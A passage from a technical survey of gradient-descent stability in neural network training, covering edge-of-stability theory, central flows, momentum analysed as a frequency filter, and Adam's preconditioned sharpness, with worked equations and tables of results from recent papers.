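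While a is small, a gradient step moves the parameters by −η∇f and so changes the sharpness by ηα, where α = −∇f·∇S. Progressive sharpening means that α is positive, so y grows by ηα per step.

Along e, the loss is close to a parabola with curvature 2/η + y, so each step multiplies the displacement a by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). When y is positive, a changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

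Eventually the swings are wide enough for the curvature to vary along them. Expanding the gradient one order further gives

∇f(x\* + ae) ≈ ∇f(x\*) + aSe + (a²/2)∇S

The last term contains ∇S because the third derivative of f, applied twice to e, measures how the curvature along e changes as the parameters move. A descent step subtracts this term and so lowers the sharpness. Since a is squared, the term has the same direction whether a is positive or negative, so its effect accumulates over steps, whereas the aSe terms nearly cancel from one step to the next.

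A valley whose steepness is itself a parameter shows why this happens. Let the loss be f = sa²/2, where s is the steepness and a is the distance from the valley floor. The derivative of f with respect to s is a²/2, which is zero on the floor and positive everywhere else. Away from the floor, gradient descent therefore reduces s, which widens the valley.

With γ = |∇S|², each step lowers the sharpness by ηγa²/2. Putting the pieces together gives

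aₖ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₖ)aₖ

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η(α − γaₖ²/2)

The two forces on sharpness balance when |a| equals δ = √(2α/γ). If r = |a|/δ measures the oscillation in units of this balance point, the second line becomes yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηα(1 − rₖ²). As an example, take η = 0.01 and α = 100. The threshold is then 200, and without oscillation sharpness would rise by 1 per step. Starting at the threshold with r = 0.5:

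| Step | Sharpness | Oscillation r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 205.8 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 208.7 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 206.5 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 199.8 | 1.78 |
| 28 | 191.8 | 1.55 |
| 33 | 188.4 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 192.3 | 0.42 |
| 49 | 200.3 | 0.28 |

Sharpness peaks at step 15, when r passes 1. Sharpness is still above the threshold then, so the oscillation keeps growing until step 24, by which time it is large enough to push sharpness well below 200. The oscillation adds a²/η to the loss, so the loss spike peaks nine steps after sharpness does. Damian and colleagues point out that the continuous-time version of these equations is the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, which has the same lag between the two populations.

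A smaller initial oscillation produces a larger cycle, because sharpness has longer to grow before anything counteracts it. When r starts at 0.1, sharpness rises to 220.5 and then falls to 169.6.

We cannot use the recursion to determine whether real cycles grow or shrink, because the growth it produces is of the same order as the terms dropped in deriving it. In the last row of the table, the cycle ends with r = 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the next one will be larger. Linearizing at the balance point gives a spectral radius of √(1 + 2η²α), about 1.01 here, so the balance point is slightly unstable. The continuous-time version repeats the same cycle forever, whereas in the experiments of Damian and colleagues the cycles shrank until the oscillation settled near δ.

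It is not well understood why they shrink, according to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025). In the paper's toy network, the sharpness at which the sudden drop begins depends on numerical precision, and high precision can even make the loss blow up. The recursion suggests that precision matters because the oscillation can shrink to the level of rounding error while sharpness is below the threshold, and finer rounding lets the next cycle start from a smaller value.

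Damian and colleagues also prove a more careful version. They compare gradient descent with projected gradient descent, an idealized method that takes the same steps but returns to the region S ≤ 2/η after each one. They prove that gradient descent stays close to the projected path, apart from an oscillation that the theory predicts. The loss falls over the long run because it falls along the projected path, where the constraint blocks only a few directions.

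The theorem assumes progressive sharpening, only one Hessian eigenvalue near the threshold, and bounded higher derivatives of the loss. It covers a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), the same scaling as the length of a cycle, so the proof does not extend to a whole training run. The predictions still tracked loss and sharpness well in a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer, all trained with squared error. Logistic loss often violated the assumption about the fourth derivative and required modified equations. Once several eigenvalues reached the threshold, the motion looked much more chaotic.

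### Central flows

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies the average path of the parameters rather than trying to predict each swing.

Averaging the expanded gradient removes the term in a, because the swings to either side cancel, but keeps the term in a². Write σ² for the average of a², the variance of the oscillation. In continuous time, with one unit of t per training step, the averaged parameters follow

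dx/dt = −η[∇f(x) + (σ²/2)∇S(x)]

Under this equation sharpness changes at the rate η(α − γσ²/2). In experiments it stays at 2/η, so the rate must be zero, and only one variance makes it so:

σ² = 2α/γ = −2∇f·∇S/|∇S|²

This is the square of the balance point δ. Substituting it back removes the gradient's component along ∇S, so the averaged path moves along the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, dx/dt = −η∇f(x), which has no stability limit. The central flow imposes the limit by taking the plateau at 2/η as an observed fact, then derives the path, the variance and the loss from it.

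When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three requirements determine Σ: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the oscillation must lie entirely in the directions that have reached the threshold, and no variance may be negative. Additional unstable directions therefore cause no special difficulty here, although they made the step-by-step analysis nearly intractable.

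The main test used a vision Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The largest Hessian eigenvalue reached the 2/η threshold of 200 around step 2,900, and the second largest reached it around step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout, while its distance from gradient flow kept growing. When three directions were unstable, Σ correctly gave the variance in each, even though the individual swings looked erratic. The central flow also predicts the smoothed training loss, which it gives as the loss on the averaged path plus tr(Σ)/η. This prediction closely matched the measured curve. Similar tests succeeded on several other architectures.

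The derivation is informal, so the case for central flows depends on these measurements. The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Large spikes can cause it to deviate from the optimizer's path, and small errors in Σ can accumulate over a long run. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, which is a drawback because language models are trained with cross-entropy.

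One proven result is that the loss never rises along the central flow. The flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves the parameters faster, and it confines them to a smaller region because it lowers the ceiling 2/η.

### Deriving the threshold, and proving convergence

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, obtain the ceiling without assuming it. They treat two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod with centre c and half-length vector d. The vector d may flip at every step, but the matrix Σ = ddᵀ changes smoothly, so a differential equation can follow it. If g₊ and g₋ are the gradients at c + d and c − d, the equations are

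dc/dt = −(η/2)(g₊ + g₋) + a correction of order η²

dΣ/dt = (η²/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − 2Σ

On a parabola with curvature λ and the rod centred at the minimum, the second equation becomes dΣ/dt = (η²λ²/2 − 2)Σ, so the rod shrinks exactly when λ < 2/η.

Regis and Chewi also solve the case of a parabola with a fourth-order correction. The earlier run with λ = 20 diverged at η = 0.11 on the loss 10x². If the loss is changed to 10x² − 5x⁴, the curvature at zero still exceeds the threshold of 18.2, but it decreases away from zero. Rod Flow predicts a steady oscillation between about −0.30 and 0.30, and substituting these values into the gradient descent update confirms that it has exactly this two-step cycle.

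Both theoretical results are one-dimensional. On networks, Regis and Chewi compared Rod Flow with the central flow, starting both after the turbulent first phase at the threshold. Rod Flow was more accurate on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network and a Transformer. It is simpler to use in practice because it does not require solving a constrained problem for Σ at every moment. Like the central flow, it cannot follow sudden large spikes.

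For a bounded oscillation to converge, the parameters must also be able to drift to a flatter region, which requires at least two dimensions. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves convergence for losses of the form ℓ(uv), where u and v are two weights and ℓ has a minimum at some value z of their product. Every pair with uv = z is a minimum with sharpness ℓ″(z)(u² + v²), so minima are sharper when u and v differ more in magnitude.

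Gan's condition is that

3(ℓ‴)² − ℓ″ℓ⁗ > 0

at the minimum, where the primes denote successive derivatives. It ensures that when sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the product uv settles into a small two-step oscillation instead of diverging. Meanwhile, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(ℓ′)². The weights slowly become more balanced, sharpness falls, and once it is below the threshold the oscillation dies out. For small η, a run that starts far enough above the threshold ends just below it, at

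S ≈ 2/η − 3η(ℓ″)⁴/[3(ℓ‴)² − ℓ″ℓ⁗]

Two-class cross-entropy satisfies the condition everywhere. With a label of one half, the gap below 2/η is only about 0.375η. For plain squared error, the left side of the condition is exactly zero, so the theorem does not apply, but squared error with additional layers satisfies the condition.

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends the argument to any number of parameters. Large networks typically have whole surfaces of minima, and the theorem concerns a run that starts near one of them. Suppose the sharpness at that minimum is exactly 2/η. The run then converges to some point on the surface if the following conditions hold:

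- The loss has four continuous derivatives.
- The Hessian has a single largest eigenvalue at each minimum and is flat only along the surface.
- Sharpness changes, to first order, as one moves along the surface from the starting minimum.
- A quantity called the first Lyapunov coefficient, which generalizes the left side of Gan's earlier condition, is positive.

The last condition is the hardest to justify. Gan measured a closely related quantity in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes and found it positive at the edge of stability, but no theory explains why it should be. Both theorems are also local, so they assume that training starts close to a minimum, whereas the runs in the 2021 experiments reached the threshold with much of their training left.

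Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, makes a global claim from much weaker assumptions. The loss need only be twice continuously differentiable and bounded below. Let dₖ now be the full step xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and let cₖ be a weighted average of the curvature along that step. Expanding the loss gives an exact formula for its change:

f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ) = −(|dₖ|²/2)(2/η − cₖ)

Summing over K steps makes the left side collapse to the total change in loss:

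Σ|dₖ|²(2/η − cₖ) = 2[f(x₀) − f(x_K)]

The loss is bounded below, so if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, some steps must have curvature cₖ arbitrarily close to 2/η or above it. If the loss also stays bounded above, the average of cₖ, weighted by squared step length, tends to 2/η. Litman trained a small network for 4,000 steps at each of four learning rates, and the weighted average approached 2/η at each rate.

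The identity holds for every run, including those that stay far from the threshold, so Litman's claim that it forces training to the threshold from any starting point is too strong. On the parabola with λ = 20 and η = 0.05, the first step lands on the minimum and training ends. The squared step length is 1, the loss falls by 10, and both sides of the identity equal 20, but the curvature stays at 20, below the threshold of 40. The theorem shows that if the parameters travel far while the loss changes little, they must be bouncing across directions with curvature near 2/η. It does not show why a network gets into that situation, and Litman acknowledges that it does not predict how long the curvature stays near 2/η or how fast the loss falls.

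### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Every account so far either assumes progressive sharpening or starts after it has happened. In 2026, Gan's papers and Rod Flow all list its cause as an open problem. Without knowing the cause, nobody can compute from the data and architecture alone whether a run at a given learning rate will reach the threshold.

The most concrete proposal comes from Yoo and colleagues, who study a linear network with one neuron per layer. In the two-layer case, the first layer is a vector of weights and the second a single number v that multiplies the result. Let σᵢ be the strength of the data along its i-th principal direction (a singular value of the data matrix), and let dᵢ now be the component of the labels along that direction. The dataset's "difficulty" is

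Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the data barely vary, because the network then needs large weights to fit them. If the two layers are balanced, v² equals √Q at the end of training, and for N examples the final sharpness is at least

(1/N)(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)

For example, suppose N = 100 and there are two directions, with strengths 10 and 1. If labels of total length 10 lie entirely along the strong direction, Q is 1 and the final sharpness is 2. If they lie along the weak direction, Q is 100 and the final sharpness is about 10. The sharpness is higher in the second case because the weights have to grow more to fit the labels, and larger weights also amplify the strong direction, which sets the sharpness.

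This fits some observations of real networks. Sharpening is stronger with more training data, and the difficulty Q rises with the number of examples in the image and speech datasets that Yoo and colleagues checked. They report that Q also helps predict the final sharpness in larger, nonlinear fully connected networks. But the proof is for linear networks, and Q's ability to predict how far sharpness rises doesn't show that Q causes the rise in a Transformer.

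Yoo and colleagues also describe rival explanations. In 2022, Wang and colleagues attributed sharpening to growth in the output layer's weights. The two-layer model is consistent with this, since v is its output layer. In 2024, Rosenfeld and Risteski attributed sharpening to outliers in the training data that pull the network in opposite directions. Their explanation depends on particular examples, whereas Q describes the whole dataset. One way to distinguish their explanation from the one based on Q would be to remove the outliers while holding Q fixed.

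The evidence on network width also conflicts. Cohen and colleagues found that wider networks sharpen less, which is consistent with a theoretical limit in which an infinitely wide network's Hessian stays constant during training. Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with squared error, found that the trend may not hold, and left width out of their list of key factors.

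## Momentum as a filter: predicting the threshold in the frequency domain

The threshold of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent, but most optimizers also use past gradients, which changes the sharpness at which a run becomes unstable. Frequency-domain analysis gives the new threshold for any optimizer that combines past gradients in a fixed weighted sum, without using any information about the network.

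### From memory to threshold

At step k, such an optimizer multiplies η by

q₀gₖ + q₁gₖ₋₁ + q₂gₖ₋₂ + …

where gₖ is the latest gradient. The weights define a filter with transfer function Q(z) = q₀ + q₁z⁻¹ + q₂z⁻² + …. Gradient descent has Q = 1. For unnormalized heavy-ball, the weights 1, β, β² and so on add up to the familiar filter z/(z − β).

On the frozen quadratic model, the gradient along a direction with curvature λ is λx. If x follows the signal zᵏ, the update requires

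z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0

The roots of this characteristic equation are the poles of the whole loop, and they must all lie inside the unit circle for the loop to be stable. As ηλ grows from zero, the roots trace paths called the root locus, and the threshold is the value of ηλ at which a root first leaves the circle.

For gradient descent, the only root moves left from 1 as ηλ increases and reaches −1 at the usual threshold, ηλ = 2. *Temporal Variabilities Limit Convergence Rates in Gradient-Based Online Optimization* (2025) uses such plots for design. It places the root at ρ for the smallest curvature and at −ρ for the largest, so convergence is at least as fast as ρᵏ for every curvature in between.

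Heavy-ball with β = 0.9 has two roots, which start at 1 and 0.9 when ηλ = 0. As ηλ increases, they meet at ηλ = 0.0026 and become a complex pair that moves around a circle of radius √0.9 ≈ 0.949. At ηλ = 3.797 the roots meet again on the negative real axis and separate, and one passes −1 at ηλ = 3.8, the known stability limit of 2(1 + β).

With η = 0.1, the sharpness threshold is 38 for unnormalized heavy-ball and 20 for gradient descent. For normalized heavy-ball it is 380, because the steps are a tenth as long. Both roots have magnitude 0.949 until the curvature reaches 37.97, so the run converges at the same rate almost until it becomes unstable. These thresholds are exact for quadratics, but the worst-case guarantees for other convex losses are much stricter.

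Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, prove a general rule. On the unit circle z = e^(iω), where ω is the angle the signal turns through at each step. Solving the characteristic equation for ηλ gives

ηλ = (1 − e^(iω))/Q(e^(iω))

Since ηλ is real and positive, only frequencies where the right side is also real and positive matter. The threshold k\* is the smallest value the right side takes at those frequencies. If the root leaves the unit circle at −1, where the signal flips sign at every step, then k\* = 2/Q(−1). Unnormalized heavy-ball has a gain of 1/1.9 at this frequency, so k\* is again 3.8.

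### Why two averages can be less stable than one

The right side of that equation is positive only if the filter delays the signal by an angle of (180° − ω)/2. This angle is zero for a sign-flipping signal, which has ω = 180°, and increases up to 90° for slower oscillations. A single running average always delays these slower oscillations by less than the required angle, so heavy-ball can become unstable only by flipping sign. The same holds for any method whose filter is a positively weighted sum of running averages, including Nesterov's.

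Some optimizers instead pass the gradients through two successive running averages, whose delays add. With two identical averages, the total delay reaches the required angle at some lower frequency if β exceeds 1/3.

For example, take two normalized averages with β = 0.5. At ηλ = 3, the characteristic equation becomes

(z − 0.25)(z² − z + 1) = 0

The second factor has roots on the unit circle at ±60°, so the instability is an oscillation that repeats every six steps. The formula 2/Q(−1) would wrongly give a threshold of 18. One average with β = 0.5 is stable up to 6, so adding the second halves the threshold to 3, even though it smooths the gradients further.

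Lee and Lee checked the rule on a one-parameter quadratic. For two averages applied one after the other, with β = 0.7 and 0.85, it predicts a threshold of 0.681. Runs were stable at 0.681 and unstable at 0.684. The formula for sign-flipping gives 139.8, about 200 times too high.

### The filter's gain as part of the learning rate

At the other end of the frequency range, z = 1 and the signal is constant. The filter's zero-frequency gain, Q(1), is the sum of its weights, and the effective learning rate is h = ηQ(1). For unnormalized heavy-ball, h = η/(1 − β). *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) warns that this rate may not capture the effect of momentum when momentum and the learning rate are large.

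Besides rescaling the step, momentum reduces noise by averaging gradients. The benefit is limited in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a random mini-batch of the data, because momentum filters out rapid fluctuations that would mostly have cancelled anyway. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the gradient is constant apart from independent noise. Normalized momentum with β = 0.9 then cuts the noise variance of each step by a factor of 19. However, each noisy gradient also affects later steps, and the errors add up. After a thousand steps, the variance of the final position is less than 1% below that of plain SGD.

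They prove that SGD with and without momentum behave alike when both use the same small h. They find the same in experiments with small and medium batches on ImageNet, a large image collection, and in fine-tuning a language model. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) reports a similar match on LSTMs, an older type of language network, particularly after the early phase of training.

Gradient descent with and without momentum stop matching at larger learning rates. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD*, trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full batches. At h = 0.01, the two methods had nearly identical loss curves throughout. At h = 0.1, the curves agreed for the first few epochs, until plain gradient descent began to oscillate and fell behind, just after the curvature along its steps jumped. The root locus predicts this,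 because at equal h, heavy-ball with β = 0.9 stays stable at up to 19 times the sharpness that plain gradient descent does.

### Ten optimizers on one problem

Lee and Lee (September 2026) tested this with ten optimizers in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*. They trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps per run, always from the same starting point, with a batch size of 4,096 and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. The curves of final loss and sharpness against h nearly coincided for all ten optimizers at low learning rates. At higher rates each optimizer left the shared curve, and its sharpness then followed k\*/h, where k\* is now the threshold of the filter scaled to have Q(1) = 1.

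The table shows six of the ten. The average age is the mean delay, in steps, of the gradients that the filter combines.

| Filter | Average age | Steps per cycle at the threshold | Threshold k\* | h at which runs reached the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SGD) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 38 | 0.05 |
| Nesterov, β = 0.9 | 8.1 | 2 | 13.6 | 0.02 |
| Two averages, β = 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.005 |
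| Two averages, β ≈ 0.66 | 3.9 | 12 | 1.30 | 0.002 |
| Two averages, β ≈ 0.85 | 11.5 | 36 | 0.38 | 0.0007 |

Dividing k\* by the last column gives the predicted sharpness at which each optimizer reached the edge. This value lies between about 540 and 905 for all ten optimizers, although their thresholds differ by a factor of 100. This is consistent with sharpness rising along one shared curve until it reaches each optimizer's own limit. The tested learning rates were up to 1.7 times apart, so the agreement could hardly be much closer.

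Agreement at low learning rates is a weaker test, because any stable filter approximates gradient flow when the steps are small enough, and the runs at the lowest rates had barely reduced the loss. The edge of stability is harder to predict, and it depends on the filter's shape. Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum with β = 0.9 have the same zero-frequency gain, and their sharpness is nearly identical until the edge, where it differs.

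The table also shows why delay alone cannot determine stability. For small h, Lee and Lee derive the leading correction to gradient flow:

dx/dt = −∇f(x) − hαH∇f(x)

Here t advances by h at each step, H is the Hessian, and α is half a step plus the average age. For heavy-ball with β = 0.9, α is 9.5 steps, the same delay that appears in the passivity condition. The last filter in the table has a similar delay, 12 steps, but its threshold is 100 times lower. Any bound based only on delay must be almost the same for both filters.

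The results also narrow down the possible causes of progressive sharpening. Sharpness begins to rise before the optimizers separate, so the rise does not depend on the type of memory. The rise follows a different course in the two-layer network, a convolutional network and a small vision Transformer. Sharpness increases overall only if the learning rate is low enough to put the run's limit above its initial sharpness.

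### Sharpness above the predicted threshold

The full-batch experiments that Lee and Lee published in August fit the formula less well. They trained a network with five hidden layers on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using 14 optimizer configurations at five learning rates each. The configurations included Adam and other methods that rescale each parameter's step. For every run, they divided the measured sharpness by the predicted threshold and took the median of this ratio from the first time it rose above 0.75 until the last time it fell back below.

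The medians ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. For plain gradient descent, they were 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48 and 1.62. These rose with the learning rate, and four of the five exceeded the threshold. Plain gradient descent has no memory, so a mistake in the filter calculation cannot explain why those medians exceeded it.

The extremes of the range are less informative than they seem. The highest ratio, 21.07, comes from AdaGrad, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the root of its accumulated squared gradients. Lee and Lee note that the figures for AdaGrad and the related optimizer RMSProp are based on sparse contact with the threshold. Without these two, the largest ratio is 2.65, for a filter that averages twice in a row. At the low end, the cutoff of 0.75 makes much lower medians unlikely. Heavy-ball stayed between 0.82 and 0.96.

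The August and September experiments differ in network, batch size and how they summarize sharpness, so they cannot show why the results disagree. An error of 1.6 would also be hard to notice in a comparison where thresholds vary by a factor of 100. Together, the studies suggest that the root locus predicts how thresholds differ between filters much better than it predicts the exact sharpness of a given run.

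The threshold assumes that the optimizer keeps stepping along the sharpest direction. Suppose instead that two-thirds of the squared length of each gradient descent step lies along that direction, and the rest lies along directions with no curvature. The curvature along the step is then two-thirds of the sharpness, so it reaches 2/η only when the sharpness is 1.5 times that value.

### Curvature along the step taken

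Lee and Lee's correction uses this curvature. Let g be the gradient, and let the step be −ηu. If C is a suitably weighted average of the Hessian along the step, the exact change in loss is

Δf = −η g·u + (η²/2) uᵀCu

The first term is the fall in loss that the gradient alone predicts, and the second is the part of it that curvature cancels. Their corrected measure is the ratio of the two:

ζ = (η/2)(uᵀCu)/(g·u) = 1 + Δf/(η g·u)

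For gradient descent, this is η/2 times the weighted curvature in Litman's identity. The correction removes most of the excess, lowering the median for gradient descent as a whole from 1.12 to 0.98 and the extreme AdaGrad case from 21.07 to 1.00.

But the last expression shows that this agreement is partly automatic. When the gradient predicts a fall, ζ is below 1 if the loss falls and above 1 if it rises. If the gradient predicts a fall of 0.100 and the loss falls by 0.002, ζ is 0.98. Any run whose loss falls much more slowly than its gradients predict will have ζ near 1, whether or not a theory of stability is correct. The ratio also did not always settle at 1. Its reported values range from about 0 to 1.01, and for two averages in a row with β = 0.7 and 0.85 they never exceeded 0.48.

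The corrected ratio therefore cannot replace the threshold as a prediction. One can calculate k\*/η before training and then check whether sharpness stops there, but calculating ζ requires the loss after the step. Predicting sharpness from ζ would also require knowing in advance how much of each step will lie along sharp directions, which the theory does not predict. One could evaluate the loss at a proposed step and reject the step if ζ is too high, but that amounts to an ordinary line search.

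ζ is a useful diagnostic because it measures the share of predicted progress that curvature cancels, and it is quick to compute. In Lee and Lee's test on a network with 777,000 parameters, computing it took about 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 110 for the ratio based on sharpness. They leave mini-batch training, where the ratio becomes random, to later work.

### Does low-pass filtering explain why momentum helps?

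A popular explanation of momentum is that it is a low-pass filter, which keeps the steady part of the gradient and removes rapid fluctuations. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Performance Analysis of Momentum Method*, tried to turn this into a better optimizer. For heavy-ball, the gain at frequency ω is

|Q| = v/√(1 − 2β cos ω + β²)

where v is the weight on the latest gradient. Since v is 1 for unnormalized momentum and 1 − β for normalized momentum, the two gain curves have the same shape and differ only in height.

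Li and colleagues compared many filters and concluded that training should begin with nearly unfiltered gradients, then increasingly amplify low frequencies and suppress high ones. Their optimizer, FSGDM, raises β during training according to

β = t/(t + cT)

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and c = 0.033. FSGDM had the highest test accuracy in all seven of their image-classification comparisons. It beat unnormalized momentum by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points and normalized momentum by 0.5 to 5.5. They also report gains in translation and simulated robot control.

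The optimizer therefore performed better, but the experiments do not show that filtering was the reason. All the image runs started from the same learning rate η = 0.1, although the filters have different zero-frequency gains, so normalized momentum trained at a tenth of the effective learning rate of unnormalized momentum. Its disadvantage on CIFAR-100 was 0.1 points at batch size 64 but 9.9 points at 256, where the same number of epochs contains a quarter as many steps. A learning rate that is too low would produce this pattern.

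Their results for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 point the same way. Negative β gives a high-pass filter, which favors rapid fluctuations. With v = 1, they obtained:

| β | Zero-frequency gain | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 94.08 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 93.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 93.86 |
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 93.71 |
| −0.6 | 0.63 | 93.46 |
| −0.9 | 0.53 | 93.33 |

Accuracy falls as the gain falls, but smoothing weakens at the same time, so either could explain these six results. Normalized momentum with β = 0.9 helps distinguish them because it smooths strongly but has a gain of only 1. It scored 93.71%, the same as the high-pass filter with β = −0.3, which has a similar gain.

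FSGDM's zero-frequency gain is 1 + t/(cT), which rises steadily from 1 to about 31. The image runs also used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate η smoothly towards zero. Multiplying the gain by η gives an effective learning rate that starts at 0.1, peaks at about 0.86 around 40% of the way through training, then falls. Its average is 0.50, the same as for unnormalized momentum, whose effective learning rate starts at 1.0 and only falls. FSGDM is thus close to ordinary momentum with a long learning-rate warm-up. When Li and colleagues varied c and v on CIFAR-100, the best settings roughly satisfied v(1 + 1/c) = 31, so they all ended with roughly the same zero-frequency gain.

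One could isolate the effect of filtering by giving ordinary momentum the same effective learning rate as FSGDM at every step and checking whether FSGDM still performs better. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that most of the difference would disappear wherever h is small. Near the stability threshold, the changing β might still help because it also raises that threshold.

More recent work has put filters inside other optimizers. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) replaces Adam's gradient average with an adaptive filter and reports higher accuracy, especially in networks without batch normalization, which is commonly used to keep signals at a steady scale. Both versions used the same hyperparameters, so the comparison does not show how Adam would have performed with a separately tuned learning rate. The paper also describes a preliminary test in Muon,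 an optimizer that orthogonalizes its momentum.

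## Adam and Muon: stability when the step is rescaled

The filter analysis works because the weights on past gradients are fixed in advance. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the root of its average squared gradient, which depends on the run itself. To get a threshold, hold those divisors fixed and put them on the diagonal of a matrix D, called the preconditioner. Without momentum, the update is then

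xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηD⁻¹∇f(xₖ)

Let H be the Hessian of the frozen quadratic model, and measure x from its minimum. In the rescaled coordinates y = D^(1/2)x, the update becomes

yₖ₊₁ = (I − ηD^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2))yₖ

The rescaled method is equivalent to plain gradient descent on a loss with Hessian D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of divisors. The limit of 2/η therefore applies to the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, called the preconditioned sharpness. For example, suppose two parameters that do not interact have curvatures 100 and 1 and divisors 50 and 0.5. Both preconditioned curvatures are 2, so the rescaled method is stable up to η = 1, while plain gradient descent is stable only up to η = 0.02.

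With D fixed, Adam is heavy-ball with normalized momentum in these coordinates. Replacing η with (1 − β₁)η in the heavy-ball limit of 2(1 + β)/η gives the threshold on preconditioned sharpness:

2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

At β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η, or 38,000 at the common learning rate of 0.001.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, first tested this on "frozen Adam", which keeps D fixed. They then trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch versions of Adam and seven other adaptive methods. In every case the preconditioned sharpness levelled off at 38/η, although Lee and Lee's AdaGrad runs later departed from their predicted threshold.

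### The second feedback path

Under plain gradient descent, oscillation lowers sharpness only by moving the parameters to a flatter region. Under Adam, oscillation also lowers the preconditioned sharpness even if the curvature of the loss stays the same. It enlarges the gradients along the sharp direction, which increases q, the average of their squares, and a larger q shortens the steps.

The parabola f(x) = λx²/2 isolates the effect when β₁ = 0, which turns Adam into RMSProp, and ε is ignored. If x jumps back and forth between η/2 and −η/2, the gradient always has size λη/2, so √q settles at λη/2 and every step has length η, which takes x to the other side. The preconditioned curvature λ/√q is then 2/η, exactly the threshold, for every λ, because √q is proportional to λ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 20, for example, √q is 0.01 and λ/√q is 2,000. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*,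 prove that Adam with momentum has a similar two-step cycle at its own threshold.

The same thing happens in neural networks. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) reports an RMSProp run in which the preconditioned sharpness hovered at 2/η while the raw sharpness kept rising and q grew with it. If every parameter had the same q, the limit on raw sharpness would be 2√q/η, so a growing q lets the optimizer remain stable at higher curvature but shrinks the effective step, η/√q. The central-flows paper calls this trade-off "acceleration via regularization" because in practice it speeds up progress in the long run. An engineer who tracks only raw sharpness during an Adam run therefore learns little about the run's stability.

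### Active curvature

Preconditioned sharpness does not always stay at its threshold, as Fong and Yang found, especially when there is no momentum. They propose tracking the "active curvature", which is the preconditioned curvature along the rescaled gradient. With g for the gradient, it is

W = η · (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) · (gᵀD⁻¹HD⁻¹g)/(gᵀD⁻¹g)

The first two factors make the threshold 2 for every η and β₁. The table gives medians from the second half of full-batch runs on CIFAR-10, and its preconditioned sharpness values use the same scale.

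| Network | β₁ | η | Preconditioned sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0.001 | 3.35 | 2.02 |
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.07 | 1.97 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 0 | 0.0003 | 2.89 | 2.02 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| Vision Transformer | 0 | 0.0003 | 2.39 | 2.02 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 1.99 | 1.96 |

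The excess comes from directions with almost no gradient. In such a direction q decays, so the preconditioned curvature grows and raises the largest eigenvalue, even though the optimizer hardly moves in that direction. Active curvature weights each direction by the gradient along it.

Fong and Yang's most general theorem covers β₁ = 0 and a version of W that averages the Hessian along the step. It assumes that the loss is bounded below and has bounded curvature, that gradients grow without limit far from the origin, and that the Hessian is invertible at every stationary point. Unless a run lands exactly on a stationary point, W then repeatedly takes values at or below 2 and values at or above 2, within a margin proportional to ε/η. The theorem does not limit how far W moves from 2 in between. Large networks also typically violate the last assumption, because their minima form surfaces on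 which the Hessian is not invertible.

The proofs for momentum cover only quadratics. If the loss curves in a single direction, W cannot stay below about 1.991 forever at Adam's default settings. For two parameters that do not interact, the proven cutoff is at least 1.9. W can stay above 2 while the run converges if the momentum opposes the gradient strongly enough at every step.

The rows without momentum are weaker evidence than they look, because at β₁ = 0 the averaged version of W is exactly twice Lee and Lee's ratio ζ, which makes its agreement with the threshold partly automatic too. With momentum, W has no such direct link to the change in loss, but preconditioned sharpness usually works as well as W. The row with η = 0.01 is the most informative because it includes momentum and the two measures differ widely.

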